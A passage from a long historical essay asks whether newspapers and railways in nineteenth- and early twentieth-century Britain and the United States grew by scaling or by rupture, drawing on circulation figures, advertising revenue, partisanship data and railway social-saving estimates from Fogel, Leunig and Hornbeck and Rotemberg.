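Provincial papers outsold London ones by 340 million copies to 206 million in 1864, although many people in the 1860s expected the railway to wipe out local papers. Mortimer Collins, a former editor of the *Lancaster Gazette*, had written in 1863 that London would soon supply all the country's journalism. In the 1870s London publishers began sending papers out on special early trains. Journalists wrote a great deal about these trains, but according to Hobbs they made little difference to London papers' sales in the regions. The railway also carried London news to provincial printers, who could set it in type for nearby readers. Local dailies still had the larger circulation in 1920.

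Dill does not think the railway was an essential cause in the United States either, because newspapers were well established before it. Its effect was indirect, as towns sprang up along each new line, especially beyond the Mississippi, and almost every town got a newspaper. Tombstone, Arizona, had two daily papers in 1880, when it had fewer than a thousand inhabitants.

### Advertising

In 1880 American publishers earned 44 percent of their revenue from advertisements and the rest from readers. By 1925 advertisements brought in 70 percent. Dill's totals imply that readers paid about $1.57 per subscription in 1880 and about $1.53 in 1925, although prices in general had risen a good deal. Advertisers paid $1.23 per subscription in 1880 and $3.55 in 1925. These averages are crude, since a subscription may be to a daily or a quarterly, and monthlies had gained ground. Readers were paying less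 in real terms for bigger papers, and advertisers covered the difference.

Advertising was also a result of growth. Gentzkow and colleagues compared 325 city dailies from 1880 and found that an extra 10,000 copies of circulation went with a 28 percent higher advertising rate. A publisher who cut the price gained readers, charged advertisers more and could cut the price again. This loop makes it hard to say how much any one cause contributed, because a saving on paper that allowed a lower price would also raise advertising revenue.

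### The Linotype

On 2 July 1886 workmen hoisted a two-ton crate up the outside of the *New-York Tribune* building to the ninth-floor composing room. *Empire of Ink* (Wright, 2026), a history of the American press, opens with this scene. The crate held a Linotype, a typesetting machine that many of the hand compositors doubted would ever replace them. The *Tribune* had to fix many faults in the machine (Library of Congress, 2022) and did not celebrate its success in print until May 1889.

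One man with a machine did the work of three or four compositors, according to a description that History Nebraska reproduces, though some histories put the gain at sixfold. The same description gives a price of about $3,000. A typesetter earned around $4 a day in 1890, so the machine would have saved $8 to $12 a day and paid for itself in about a year, leaving out power and repairs. These savings led publishers to buy the machines. About a thousand were in use by the mid-1890s and 25,000 by 1911, according to the Skyscraper Museum.

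The Linotype cannot explain the surge of the 1880s, because hardly any newspapers had one yet. As it spread, daily circulation growth slowed from almost 9 percent a year in the 1880s to 6 percent in the 1890s and 5 percent in the next decade. The Linotype may instead have made papers larger, which circulation figures don't measure. All the newspapers in the United States together used about 500 tons of paper in 1810, while the *Chicago Tribune* alone used 550 tons on one night in September 1927.

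### Did policy and population matter as much as machines?

Wright argues that political, demographic and commercial forces drove the growth along with technology. An adaptation of the book, Columbia Journalism Review's *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future* (2026), makes the comparison explicit. Growth from 37 newspapers after the Revolution to more than 20,000 in 1900 "owed as much to economics, public policy, and long-term demographic shifts" as to any single invention. (The 20,000 is on the high side. The census of 1899 found 18,793, including magazines.)

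The claim is almost certainly true, but it is fairly easy to satisfy because it compares three broad forces (policy, economics and population) with one machine at a time. Population growth alone accounts for about half the doublings in titles, and the series shows no clear jump when any of the machines arrived. It would be harder to show that the three forces mattered as much as all the machines together.

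The spread of towns and readers probably caused the growth in the number of titles. Of the 6,302 titles that Americans added in the 1880s, about 4,100 were weeklies. A small-town weekly at mid-century needed a hand press, two or three workers and a few hundred subscribers, and it got its news and much of its delivery from the Post Office. It mostly needed a town, but it also needed readers, and by 1890 about 13 million of the 18.5 million Americans aged 5 to 18 were in public schools.

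The case is much weaker for copies. Sales of dailies per head rose tenfold between 1850 and 1925, and it is difficult to see how that could have happened with rag paper at a cent an issue. Hand presses could not have kept up with the largest circulations either. At 250 copies an hour, a daily that sold a million copies would have needed 400 presses running for ten hours, each with its own set of type. Wright's book stops in the 1880s, about when these limits began to matter, and so leaves out most of the mass-circulation press.

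In 1928 Dill roughly ranked the causes of newspaper growth. He judged that it would have been impossible without a larger and better-educated population, "almost impossible" without better machinery, transport and cheap paper, and "greatly hampered" without the telegraph and favourable postal laws. He offers no calculation for this order, but it fits the figures reasonably well, except that the British evidence suggests policy should rank higher, since heavy enough taxes could hold back newspapers even when they had steam power.

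### Where the growth stopped

The number of newspaper titles stopped growing long before the number of copies did. Illinois had 96 titles in 1850, 1,273 in 1900, 1,260 in 1910 and 1,070 in 1920, according to census counts compiled by the University of Illinois Library. The count fell to 727 in 1930, though some of the drop probably comes from a higher census threshold. Across the United States, the number of dailies peaked at 2,600 in 1909, while the number of titles relative to population peaked in 1890, at 280 per million people. In England, growth in the number of titles slowed to less than 1 percent a year between 1886 and 1896.

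The First World War made things worse by raising the price of paper, and many weaker papers closed, but it cannot have caused a halt that began in the 1890s. The country was largely settled by then, so fewer new towns needed a first newspaper. The new machinery also favoured large papers, because a $60,000 press was cheap per copy only for a publisher who sold a great many copies. Among the big cities that Gentzkow and colleagues studied, the share with three or more dailies fell from about 65 percent in 1890 to about 55 percent in 1920.

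Readers of a paper that closed generally moved to another. The average American daily sold about 3,700 copies in 1880, 9,300 in 1909 and 17,700 in 1925. The country had roughly as many dailies in 1925 as in 1900, but they sold two and a half times as many copies.

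## Did the newspaper of 1925 do something the newspaper of 1825 could not?

Most American newspaper editors in 1825 also organised party business in their towns. They filled their four pages with what we would now call editorials and lived partly on party subsidies and government patronage (Baldasty 1991, *The Nineteenth-Century Origins of Modern American Journalism*). They wrote for voters, who were white men. By 1900 advertisers supplied up to two-thirds of a newspaper's revenue, and publishers thought of the reader as a shopper, ideally a woman with money to spend on her household.

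That looks like a change in what a newspaper was for, and printing more copies of the 1825 paper would not obviously have produced it. Historians have dated the change anywhere from the 1830s to the 1890s, and other historians have disputed each date.

### Did the penny press invent news?

In the usual textbook account, a popular press emerged after machine-made paper and steam presses made newspapers cheaper and more people learned to read. According to Macmillan's *The Penny Press Era*, a newspaper of the late 1820s cost about six cents, and a year's subscription cost more than most skilled workers earned in a week.

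The sociologist Michael Schudson reversed this account in *Discovering the News* (1978). He thought it more accurate to say that the penny papers brought steam power into American journalism than that steam produced the penny papers. The *New York Sun*, for example, started on a hand press. He also doubted that literacy came first. He thought the cause was social. In the 1830s markets and elections opened up to ordinary white men, in what he called a "democratic market society", and publishers found that they could sell these men information about the world without a party's money behind them. He argued from this that the penny press invented the modern concept of news.

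Mitchell Stephens, who wrote a history of news, objected that people had been exchanging news for centuries. Schudson's *Preparing the Minds of the People* (1991) kept the claim but narrowed it to news that satisfies a general curiosity about the world and gives people something to talk about. When Shakespeare's Richard III asks "What news?", he wants military intelligence.

The definition is useful, but it doesn't fit the date. Schudson's own lecture mentions a coffee house in Lexington, Kentucky, that kept files of 42 newspapers from around the country in the first decade of the century. The lecture also cites William Gilmore's study of reading in the upper Connecticut valley between 1780 and 1835, which credits rural weeklies with spreading the ideal of being up to date. People who read a paper from several states away were presumably curious about the world in general, decades before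 the penny papers.

John Nerone's *The Mythology of the Penny Press* (1987) criticized the usual account of the penny press, partly for its dates but also for its moral. His main complaint, quoted in Conboy's *Journalism and the Democratic Market Society* (2017), was that democracy means rule by the people, which is "quite different from equality in the marketplace". Historians who confuse the two give the impression that newspapers can serve democracy only if they are commercial.

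The journal printed four replies. Schudson answered that he had described the rise of a bourgeois democracy that rested on commerce, and had not set out to celebrate it. John Pauly thought Nerone was right to notice that "popular" and "mass commercial" do not mean the same thing. Conboy replies that selling to a mass public is one of the things "popular" means, and thinks that anyone who reads papers from early and mid-century will see a distinct rupture. Conboy has read many of these papers, so this judgement about their tone and content deserves some weight, but it is little evidence of how common the new style was.

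### How long did party newspapers last?

The evidence is against the belief that penny papers freed journalism from the parties. Oi (2010), in *米国ジャーナリズム史における政治的独立性の「神話」* (a study of the "myth" of political independence in American journalism), reports that President Andrew Jackson gave public office to more than fifty journalists. A generation later, Abraham Lincoln appointed editors as consuls, postmasters and customs officers. Penny papers were political too. The early penny press had a populist tone, according to The Brooklyn Rail (2005), because its publishers wanted regular readers among shopkeepers, mechanics and labourers, many of whom had just been through the radical campaigns of the Workingmen's Movement. According to Oi, Schudson now accepts that partisanship lasted until the end of the nineteenth century.

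Gentzkow and colleagues counted the daily papers in the largest American cities that described themselves as independent:

| Year | Independent share of dailies | Independent share of circulation | Copies sold per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 11% | 26% | 0.19 |
| 1880 | 30% | 53% | 0.25 |
| 1890 | 35% | 51% | 0.42 |
| 1900 | 34% | 42% | 0.45 |
| 1910 | 45% | 52% | 0.58 |
| 1920 | 62% | 73% | 0.61 |

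Nearly forty years after the *Sun* first appeared, 80 to 90 percent of big-city dailies still declared support for a party. The 1920 figure includes papers that called themselves "independent Republican" or "independent Democratic". Without them, it is 40 percent.

The language of reporting changed as well. Gentzkow and colleagues searched digitised newspapers, mostly from small towns, for the word "slander", which editors used to dismiss stories that hurt their side. They compared its frequency with that of a neutral word, "January", to allow for the changing quantity of print. "Slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and about a thirtieth as often in the 1920s.

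They attribute the change to larger markets. A publisher who slants the news may get favours from politicians, or just enjoy it, but loses readers who want reliable information. A larger market has more of these readers to lose, so slanting costs more there. In support, they find that independent papers gained the largest share of sales in the cities whose populations grew most.

The timing of sales growth does not match the spread of independence so well. In the 1880s sales per head rose by two-thirds, but the independent share of dailies rose by only five percentage points. Independence spread fastest in the 1870s, when sales per head rose by about 30 percent, and in the 1910s, when they rose by only 5 percent. Part of the jump in the 1870s comes from new categories in the directories, but on the narrow definition the share still more than doubled. The 1870s brought the scandals of President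 Grant's administration and a reaction against them, and the 1910s were a decade of political reform. Oi adds that civil service reform left parties with fewer jobs to hand out, and the secret ballot made it harder for them to reward voters. Growth probably gave publishers the means to do without a party, but party support also had to become less valuable to them. Even then, the change was one of degree, since a ninth of the big-city dailies were already independent in 1870.

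### The 1870 Education Act

The historian Harold Perkin, in *The Origins of the Popular Press* (1957), and the critic Raymond Williams, in *The Long Revolution* (1961), traced Britain's popular press back through the cheap Sunday papers of the first half of the nineteenth century. Both rejected the belief that the Education Act of 1870 had taught the masses to read and that Alfred Harmsworth, later Lord Northcliffe, had then given them something to read. "No historical myth dies harder", Perkin wrote. The Act, introduced by W. E. Forster, set up local boards to build schools where there were too few, and Harmsworth launched the *Daily Mail* at a halfpenny in 1896.

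The evidence on reading supports them. Hobbs (2018), in *Who Read What*, another chapter of the book on England's local press, reports that half the British population read penny weekly magazines in the early 1850s. In 1854 the prison chaplain in Preston, a Lancashire cotton town, investigated what two local bookshops sold to factory hands. Penny magazines sold best, and the shops' combined sales of magazines and "penny dreadfuls" exceeded the combined sales of two of the town's newspapers, though one shop was a wholesaler. Newspapers in Preston then cost 4½d. National newspaper sales rose about sixfold in the ten years after the repeal of the stamp duty, before the Act passed.

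Northcliffe's commercial formula was not new either. The first issue of the *News of the World*, in October 1843, told readers that only a very large sale could repay its owners' investment, and promised to serve all classes. The paper went on to mix crime, sport and human interest with some politics. For decades, this kind of paper came out only once a week. Conboy describes British popular journalism as moving from the Sunday papers to the dailies, a process that ended only when the daily tabloids matured in the 1930s. This shift was scaling, because it made a product people already bought every week available every day.

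Schooling still mattered. Hobbs finds that over the second half of the century, people who had listened to newspapers became readers, and readers became buyers. More schooling must have helped listeners become readers, especially in Preston, where literacy was low.

Raymond Williams did think that something new happened in the 1890s, but in newspaper finance rather than journalism. Northcliffe's papers depended on a new kind of mass advertising, which let him sell a paper for less than it cost to produce. The American figures show that publishers reached that position gradually, over several decades. Kevin Williams, in *Free Press, Free Market?*, counts Perkin's essay as an early piece of "history from below". That approach explains very well why a public was waiting, but less well why so few people came to own the papers it read.

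### Who could afford to start a newspaper?

In 1860 radical newspapers were still a force in British popular journalism, although the working-class movement behind them had been defeated and divided. Fifty years later the movement was growing fast, but its press was tiny. In the 1918 general election the Labour Party won 22 percent of the vote without the full support of any national daily or Sunday paper.

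The historian James Curran used this mismatch to reject the usual explanation, that radical papers died because the public had lost interest in radical politics. He also doubted that readers simply preferred entertainment, because radical editors of the 1830s had mixed crime and human-interest stories with their politics and had sold well.

Curran put much of the blame on the cost of entry. In 1837, supporters in northern towns subscribed most of the £690 that launched the *Northern Star*, the main paper of the Chartist campaign for the vote. It covered its costs almost at once. Lord Beaverbrook spent about £2 million on the *Sunday Express*, launched in 1918, before it broke even. Entry costs rose in the United States too. Charles Dana, who edited the *Sun*, estimated that starting a solid New York daily took $10,000 in 1830 and $500,000 to $1 million in 1890. The $500,000 equalled about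 four hundred years of a typesetter's wages.

Curran also blamed advertising. Advertisers paid less to reach poor readers and had no reason to help their political opponents, so a radical paper could have plenty of readers and still lose money. Baldasty gives American examples of advertisers putting pressure on newspapers. One New York department store tried to keep a lawsuit out of the papers, and according to Dana, five papers complied. In 1896 some advertisers cancelled contracts with newspapers that backed William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president.

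This argument is persuasive for metropolitan dailies and weaker elsewhere. *Conclusions* (Hobbs, 2018) disputes the idea that profit replaced politics as the main reason for publishing a newspaper, since people in the English provinces were still founding papers chiefly for political reasons in the twentieth century. Radicals could also still afford a weekly. Joseph Barlow Brooks, who started work in a Lancashire mill at ten, remembered his mother and brother arguing over the *Clarion*, a socialist weekly, in a house that also took two local papers. By 1925 the labour movement also had a daily, the *Daily Herald*, which the Trades Union Congress had taken over in 1922 because it could not cover its costs.

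The rising cost of starting a newspaper is the clearest case of size alone changing how people organised the press. Without anyone having to intend it, bigger presses made each copy cheaper but a new rival paper more expensive to start, until a group that could have paid for a newspaper in 1837 could no longer do so. This is an odd sort of rupture in that it made something impossible. The exclusion was not wholly new, because the stamp duty had been designed to price the poor out, and radical publishers of the 1830s had often broken the law to get round it.

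### From debating to consuming

*The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argues that as newspapers became large businesses, a public that had debated culture and politics came to consume them instead. By "public sphere" Habermas meant the space between the state and private life in which people argue about matters of common concern, an idea he took from Immanuel Kant's writing on the public use of reason before a reading public. In his account, middle-class men in the eighteenth century met in coffee houses and clubs, read the same papers and tried to persuade one another. As the papers grew, their owners began to sell news and entertainment as goods.

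If this is right, it is a change in kind that growth in the old debating public would not have produced. But the claim depends on the earlier press having been a place of reasoned argument. Brooke (2002), in *To be 'Read by the Whole People'*, a study of the American press before the Civil War, quotes John Quincy Adams complaining in the 1820s of opponents who filled "column upon column" with anything that might disgrace him. Brooke also finds, comparing counties in 1840 and 1844, that voter turnout tended to be lower where newspapers were easier to get. Northern voters with plenty to read did not necessarily go to the polls, while many Southern voters with little to read did. Brooke still sees a turning point in the 1830s, from a classical public sphere to a crowded marketplace of opinion.

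Hobbs tested the second half of the story in Preston by looking at where people read newspapers and which ones were available there. In 1854 a commercial news room in the town advertised access to 24 titles for a penny. The free library had 48 titles plus the local papers when it opened in 1879, and 171 by 1900. Most such rooms carried papers of opposing politics, although one reader complained in 1869 that the businessmen's news room took thirteen Liberal papers and only one Conservative paper. Middle-class news rooms did decline, as Habermas's account implies, because their members began to read at home. But reading rooms run by the Co-operative movement and by political clubs flourished, and people went there to talk as well as to read.

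The diary of John O'Neil, a weaver born in 1810, shows how the commercial press brought one reader more politics. From 1856 he walked a mile into Clitheroe every Saturday evening to read a newspaper at an inn. In December 1861 he joined a reading room for a penny a week, "so I will see a daily paper regular". When a Liberal club opened a news room in 1872, he was soon going almost every other day.

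Hobbs also finds that readers' letters suggest people moved less freely between papers of different views by the end of the century, and that most used the press to confirm what they already believed. He describes the local public sphere as splintered. It had become larger, more working-class and more divided, but that does not mean it had become passive. Preston is only one town, with an unusually strong tradition of political participation, so it cannot settle the question for the whole country. But the evidence from Preston is useful because Habermas's theory concerns what ordinary readers did, and direct evidence of that is scarce.

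### Scissors and paste

Early nineteenth-century American editors filled much of their papers with one another's work. They mailed each other copies, free of charge under the postal law, and their offices clipped whatever looked useful from the copies they received. Large papers had a full-time "exchange editor", who, as Ryan Cordell explains in The Dish's *Going Viral In The 19th Century* (2013), sorted the clippings into drawers by length, so that a column three inches short could be filled from the drawer of three-inch pieces. The finished paper then went to other editors, who clipped from it in turn.

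No law stopped this, and few editors saw anything wrong with it. In 1856 the new editor of the *Houma Ceres* in Louisiana told readers that his "principal assistant" would be the scissors, since a good selection was better than a bad editorial. *Newspapers for a New Nation* describes how frontier papers gave city editors reports from the West and received Washington news in exchange.

Cordell's research group built a program that compares digitised newspapers and finds recurring passages without needing an author or keyword to search for. Cordell (2015), in *Reprinting, Circulation, and the Network Author in Antebellum Newspapers*, reports about 40,000 reprinted texts from before 1861 in a single Library of Congress collection. Most appeared only two or three times, but some appeared in more than twenty papers. One religious reflection on mortality ran at least 50 times under half a dozen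 titles. The second most reprinted piece was a recipe for starching shirts. These figures are minimums because the collection holds only some of the papers that existed.

Cordell argues that the network was in a sense such a text's author, since the text gained its authority from being passed along. The network was slow. When Cordell told WNYC Studios that a president's annual message spread "very quickly", he meant over several months.

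### From many editors to a few firms

By the end of the nineteenth century the big papers had replaced much of this borrowing with paid staff. Baldasty describes a Boston reporter who suggested in 1850 that his paper cover a speech by the statesman Daniel Webster in a nearby town. The editor saw no need, because somebody in the audience was bound to write it up and send it in within a day or two. By 1900 every major Boston paper would probably have sent its own reporter. Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* had 1,200 employees in 1895, and metropolitan papers commonly spent $100,000 a year or more on gathering news.

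Size alone can explain most of that. A daily selling 100,000 copies on 300 days a year could spread $100,000 over 30 million copies, at a third of a cent each. For the average American daily of 1880, which sold about 3,700 copies, the same expense would have come to nine cents a copy. Size also allowed more variety. One Sunday issue of the *Pittsburgh Leader* in 1898 had articles on chopsticks, egg farming, women polar explorers and men's spring fashions. An editor in 1825 could have printed any one of these, but a four-page paper did not have room for them all.

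Borrowing became theft because of changes in the law and in what publishers regarded as property, not because of size. In 1918 the US Supreme Court stopped William Randolph Hearst's International News Service from copying the Associated Press's fresh reports. Sharing continued, but more of it was for money. In England, Hobbs notes, local papers bought ready-printed sheets and serial fiction from syndicates, and an agency in Bolton commissioned Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. The older habit persisted, and rolled-up exchange papers were still arriving from around the country when Hobbs became a local reporter in 1984.

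Ownership also became more concentrated, though counts of titles measure this only roughly. The political dailies that Gentzkow and colleagues tracked in large American cities fell from 486 in 1900 to 421 in 1920. Even so, only 31 percent of the cities had three or more dailies in 1870, and far more did in 1920. But the choice between party papers had shrunk. In 1870 just over half the cities had a Democratic and a Republican daily and no independent one. In 1920 only 8 percent did, and in nearly a third every political daily was independent. Counts of titles also miss shared ownership, since the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Times* count as three papers although Northcliffe controlled them all from 1908.

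Newspapers could already reach many people at once in 1825. Tocqueville wrote soon afterwards that only a newspaper could "drop the same thought into a thousand minds at the same moment", and reaching a million minds is the same achievement on a larger scale. But under the exchange system, no single person could put one text before readers all over a country on the same morning. A popular piece spread over months or years as dozens of editors separately decided to reprint it, and more editors would have spread it more widely but no faster.

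Reaching a whole country in a day took a very large publisher or agency and a way to move pages or words overnight. Newspapers only partly managed this in 1925. No American daily covered the whole country. In Britain the popular London papers were still becoming national, and to do so they opened second printing centres in Manchester and Glasgow and published regional editions, because readers in the north wanted their news early and some of it local.

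## How much did railways add to the transport that already existed?

English stagecoaches averaged about 2.6 miles per hour over a whole journey in 1750 and about 8 in 1829, the year before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. *Turnpike trusts and the transportation revolution in 18th century England* (Bogart 2005) calculates these speeds from journeys between 225 pairs of towns. Coach travel had therefore roughly tripled in speed before most road travellers saw a train.

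How much railways added depends on how good the roads and canals had become and on how one values the difference. Economic historians' estimates of what the United States would have lost without railways in 1890 range from less than 5 percent of national income to more than a quarter.

### Roads and canals before steam

English parishes once had to maintain the roads that ran through them. A parish could not charge travellers who were passing through, could not borrow, and gained little from mending its stretch if the next parish neglected its own. Turnpike trusts solved these problems. These were groups of local landowners and merchants whom Parliament allowed to charge tolls on a road and borrow against them, provided they spent the money on the road. Trusts typically spent 10 to 20 times as much as the parishes they replaced. By the 1830s about a thousand trusts ran 20,000 miles of road,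 roughly a sixth of the network in England and Wales.

Between 1750 and 1800 the real price of carrying goods by road fell by about 40 percent. The historian Dorian Gerhold argued that stronger horses and larger carrying firms mattered at least as much as better roads. Bogart tested this by comparing winter and summer prices. In the 1730s and 1740s carriers charged 35 to 50 percent more in winter, when rain turned the roads to mud, but by 1800 the difference had almost disappeared. Better horses would have cut costs all year, so the narrowing gap must come mainly from better surfaces. Bogart credits the turnpike trusts with about half of the fall in prices.

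The University of Cambridge's *Fixing the roads* (2026) draws on the diaries of nearly a hundred travellers, who covered almost 350,000 miles. It reports that the diarists made 77 percent of their journeys on horseback before 1760, and 73 percent in wheeled vehicles from 1760 to 1820. Stagecoach speeds rose from 4 to 8 miles an hour between the early 1700s and the early 1800s. Bogart's earlier figures show a larger gain but end at the same speed. The diarists seldom mentioned speed and cared more about arriving unhurt.

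Canals mattered more than roads for heavy goods, because a horse can pull a far bigger load on water. Americans had less existing transport than the British. In 1830 the interior of New England had navigable rivers, a handful of canals and a network of dirt and gravel roads, according to *Roads and Travel in New England 1790-1840*. Wagon drivers there still kept some traffic from the canals by lowering their own prices.

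### Track, traffic and speed

Britain had more than 13,000 miles of railway by 1871, about twice as many as in 1850, and about 20,000 by the First World War. The American network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 30,000 in 1860, 93,000 in 1880 and a peak of roughly 254,000 in 1916.

Traffic grew faster than track. *Time is money* (Leunig, 2006) reports that passengers in England and Wales travelled 2.2 billion miles by train in 1865, and that by 1891 the average person in Britain took a train every other week. Just before the First World War, British railways were carrying about 1.5 billion passengers a year. American railways moved about 76 billion ton-miles of freight in 1890 and more than 400 billion in 1920 (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). American passenger traffic peaked in 1920 and fell by about a quarter in the next five years, as people bought cars.

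Leunig also measured speed from old timetables, dividing the straight-line distance by the scheduled time on 50 busy routes and 222 minor ones. Coaches averaged 7.8 miles an hour in 1836, and trains averaged 20.1 in 1850 and 28.3 in 1910. The gain came mostly on the main lines. Minor routes, where trains stopped more often, still averaged only 20.4 in 1910.

The move from coach to train was a clear discontinuity in travel speed. Coach speeds grew about 1.4 percent a year from 1750 to 1829, and at that rate coaches would have needed about 67 years to reach 20 miles an hour. Trains reached it in 14, a little over 50 years ahead of the trend. Measured against the slower growth in coach speeds from 1800 onwards, the discontinuity is about 95 years. Even that understates the change, because horses could never have pulled a coach at 20 miles an hour.

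This is a sharper break than anything in the newspaper figures, though a faster trip between the same two towns is still scaling.

### Social saving, step by step

The usual measure of the railway's value is its "social saving", a term the American economic historian Robert Fogel coined. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) defines this as the extra amount a society would have to pay to do the same things it did after an innovation if it didn't have that innovation.

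Take an invented town with an income of $100,000 a year.

1. Count what the railway carried in a year. The town sent 1,000 tons of grain to port.
2. Find the price by rail, say $2 a ton.
3. Find the price by the next cheapest means, say $5 a ton by canal.
4. Multiply the difference by the traffic: $3 × 1,000 = $3,000.
5. Divide by income. The social saving is 3 percent.

If the town has no canal and a wagon costs $35 a ton, the same calculation for the same railway gives $33,000, or a third of the town's income.

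The calculation also assumes that the town would still ship all 1,000 tons at the higher price. If it would ship only 400, the loss on those is $1,200. The other 600 tons were worth sending at $2 but not at $5, so the loss on each is between nothing and $3, or about $900 altogether. The true loss is then about $2,100, and the social saving overstates it by almost half. Economists call the smaller figure the loss of consumer surplus. The gap between the two figures widens as the price difference grows and as customers respond more to price.

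### Fogel's case against indispensability

When Fogel began studying railways, historians took their importance for granted. One wrote that their influence on American development "can hardly be over emphasised", and the economist W. W. Rostow called them decisive in starting America's sustained growth. Fogel replied that the widespread use of railways didn't show they were important. If trains had been slightly cheaper than boats and otherwise just as good, everybody would have switched to them and the country would have gained almost nothing.

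Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) estimated how much railways added to existing transport, using the farm trade of 1890. Without railways, shipping crops between regions would have cost an extra 1 percent or so of national income, because rivers, lakes and canals already connected the main markets. If wagons had been the only alternative, the extra cost would have been over a third of national income.

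The saving on shorter trips within a region was harder to estimate. Many farms were so far from water that hauling a crop out by wagon would have cost more than the crop was worth, sometimes many times more. Fogel therefore made two estimates. For the first, alpha, he kept every shipment unchanged, and 85 percent of the resulting saving came from replacing wagons. For the second, beta, he assumed that the most remote land would go out of use. He also allowed for better roads and for 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles, which he planned from detailed maps, checking the gradients. With these adjustments, the saving on trips within regions fell as low as 0.8 percent of national product.

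Later economists usually quote 2.7 percent as Fogel's overall figure. He also roughly extended his estimate to all freight and got no more than 4.7 percent. He concluded that railways had been useful but not indispensable. He regarded his estimates as upper limits because he had assumed fixed traffic.

The economist Albert Fishlow used the same approach and estimated a saving for 1890 about twice as large as Fogel's. Leunig takes this $0.6 billion gap between two careful scholars who agreed on the method as a warning against treating any single figure as authoritative. Fishlow also found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8 percent of the total saving, because most of them ran where there was already a good water route. The larger savings came from lines that replaced wagons.

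Estimates for other countries mostly fit this pattern. For Mexico and Brazil, where canals were scarce, they range from about 20 to 40 percent of national income around 1910. For Spain they are 7.5 percent in 1878 and 11 percent in 1912. China's estimate of 0.5 percent in 1933 fits less well, perhaps because the country had built so few railways.

### British passengers and their time

Gary Hawke applied the method to England and Wales and estimated that in 1865 railways saved 4.1 percent of national income on freight and 5.8 percent on passengers. The passenger figure depended heavily on his assumption that first-class travellers would otherwise have hired a post-chaise, a private carriage with fresh horses at each stage, at two shillings a mile per person. Reviewers suspected this was too high. Leunig found from advertisements and parliamentary evidence that two shillings was the price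 of the whole carriage, which could hold three or four people, and used tenpence a mile per person instead.

He also doubted that third-class passengers would have gone by coach. A director of the Dundee and Arbroath Railway told Parliament in 1840 that his third-class passengers had "no means but going by the carriers' carts or walking". On the Manchester and Leeds line, many were handloom weavers who used to walk into Manchester once a week, and the train saved them at least half a day each.

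These changes cut the money saving from £47.7 million to £16.7 million. For third-class passengers it was negative, because walking is free. What they gained was time, which Hawke had left out. The sum for third class in 1865 goes like this:

- Passengers travelled 1,101 million miles. On foot, at 2.5 miles an hour, that is 440 million hours.
- By train, at 22.4 miles an hour, it is 49 million hours, so they saved 391 million.
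- Their average wage was about 6½ pence an hour, which makes the time worth £10.6 million.

Counting all classes, the time passengers saved was worth £15.5 million, and the total passenger saving was 5 percent of national income in England and Wales. By 1912 the total was 14 percent, with 10 percentage points from saved time and 4 from cheaper fares.

The value of time saved by rail is open to dispute. Hawke counted it as worthless for workers with fixed hours because they could not turn a saved hour into wages. That seems too low. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton pointed out in 1972 that travelers in the United States chose trains over cheaper steamboats, and the obvious reason is that they wanted to arrive sooner.

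Leunig's 14 percent overstates what passengers would have lost without railways, since many of them would not have walked instead. Allowing for the trips that people would not have made reduces it to 6 percent. He describes the later railway as "a new good: travel for the masses". For the question of scaling or rupture, the most interesting British finding is that a large part of the traffic in 1912 would not have happened at the old prices and speeds. This travel was new to the people who made the trips, though wealthier people had long travelled for pleasure.

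Bogart estimates that all the improvements to turnpike roads since 1750 produced a social saving of about 1 percent of national income in 1800 and 1.7 percent in 1820, including the value of time saved. Adding Hawke's estimate for freight to Leunig's for passengers gives very roughly 9 percent for railways in 1865. By this measure, railways saved about five times as large a share of national income as turnpikes, and reached that level in about half the time.

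### What happened to land

A social saving is a sum about freight bills. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, started from farmland instead. They gave each American county a figure for its "market access", which is roughly

market access = sum over all other counties of (population × cost of trading with that county^−θ)

where θ measures how quickly trade falls off as it gets more expensive. A county scores highly if it can trade cheaply with many people. A new line anywhere in the country can change the score, even one hundreds of miles away.

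This avoids a problem in earlier studies. Railway companies built lines in places that were already growing, so comparing counties with and without a railway mixes up cause and effect. A distant line that opens up a market for a county's wheat is much less likely to have been built because of that county.

"Railroads and American Economic Growth: A 'Market Access' Approach" measures the effect of railways through land values, because land cannot move. If transport gets worse, workers and money can leave, and the loss shows up in the price of the farms they leave behind. The paper estimates that without railways, American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60 percent less. Farmland was only one part of the economy, however, and a year's return on the lost value comes to 3.2 percent of national product. That is close to Fogel's estimate, which he reached by a quite different method.

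### Why the newest estimate is so much larger

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) applies the same idea of market access to census returns on manufacturing from 1860 to 1880. It estimates that national productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7 percent lower without railways, a loss equal to about twelve years of growth at the rate of the time. Productivity here means the value of everything produced minus the cost of producing it.

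The difference comes from Fogel's assumption that an extra dollar spent on labour, materials or machines produced about a dollar of output, so that if a workshop closed for lack of cheap transport, its workers and materials would be worth as much elsewhere. Census returns suggest otherwise, because manufacturers' costs came to only about 80 percent of their sales. Hornbeck and Rotemberg read this as a sign that firms were too small, because they could not borrow enough or kept prices high. On that reading, each extra dollar firms spent would have produced more than a dollar of value, so anything that made them expand brought a gain beyond any savings on freight.

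Suppose that each of the 600 tons no longer shipped from the invented town would have been worth $10 more than it cost to produce, on top of any gain to the shippers. That adds $6,000 to the $2,100 loss.

A similar multiplication gives most of the national figure. Across the economy, about 13 cents of every dollar of sales was surplus over cost. Without railways, the labour, materials and other inputs in use would have fallen by about two-thirds. Total sales were 1.6 times national income, since many goods are sold more than once. Together these figures give a loss of about 21 percent. The rest of the national figure arises because production would have shifted towards counties where the surplus was smaller.

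Inputs fall by so much because Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that, without railways, workers would have gone elsewhere, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as before. The population of the United States in 1890 would then have been about 21 million, 66 percent lower than it was and smaller than in 1850. If everybody stays, the productivity loss is only 5.5 percent, but workers' living standards fall by a third as they crowd into the counties near water. If immigrants and their children are left out, which lowers the population by a third, the productivity loss is 14 percent.

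The choice between these cases depends less on railways than on whose output is counted. A Norwegian who stays in Norway is a loss to the American economy, but he still works and produces there. The 26.7 percent is therefore a sensible estimate of how much smaller the American economy would have been, but a poor estimate of how much poorer people would have been.

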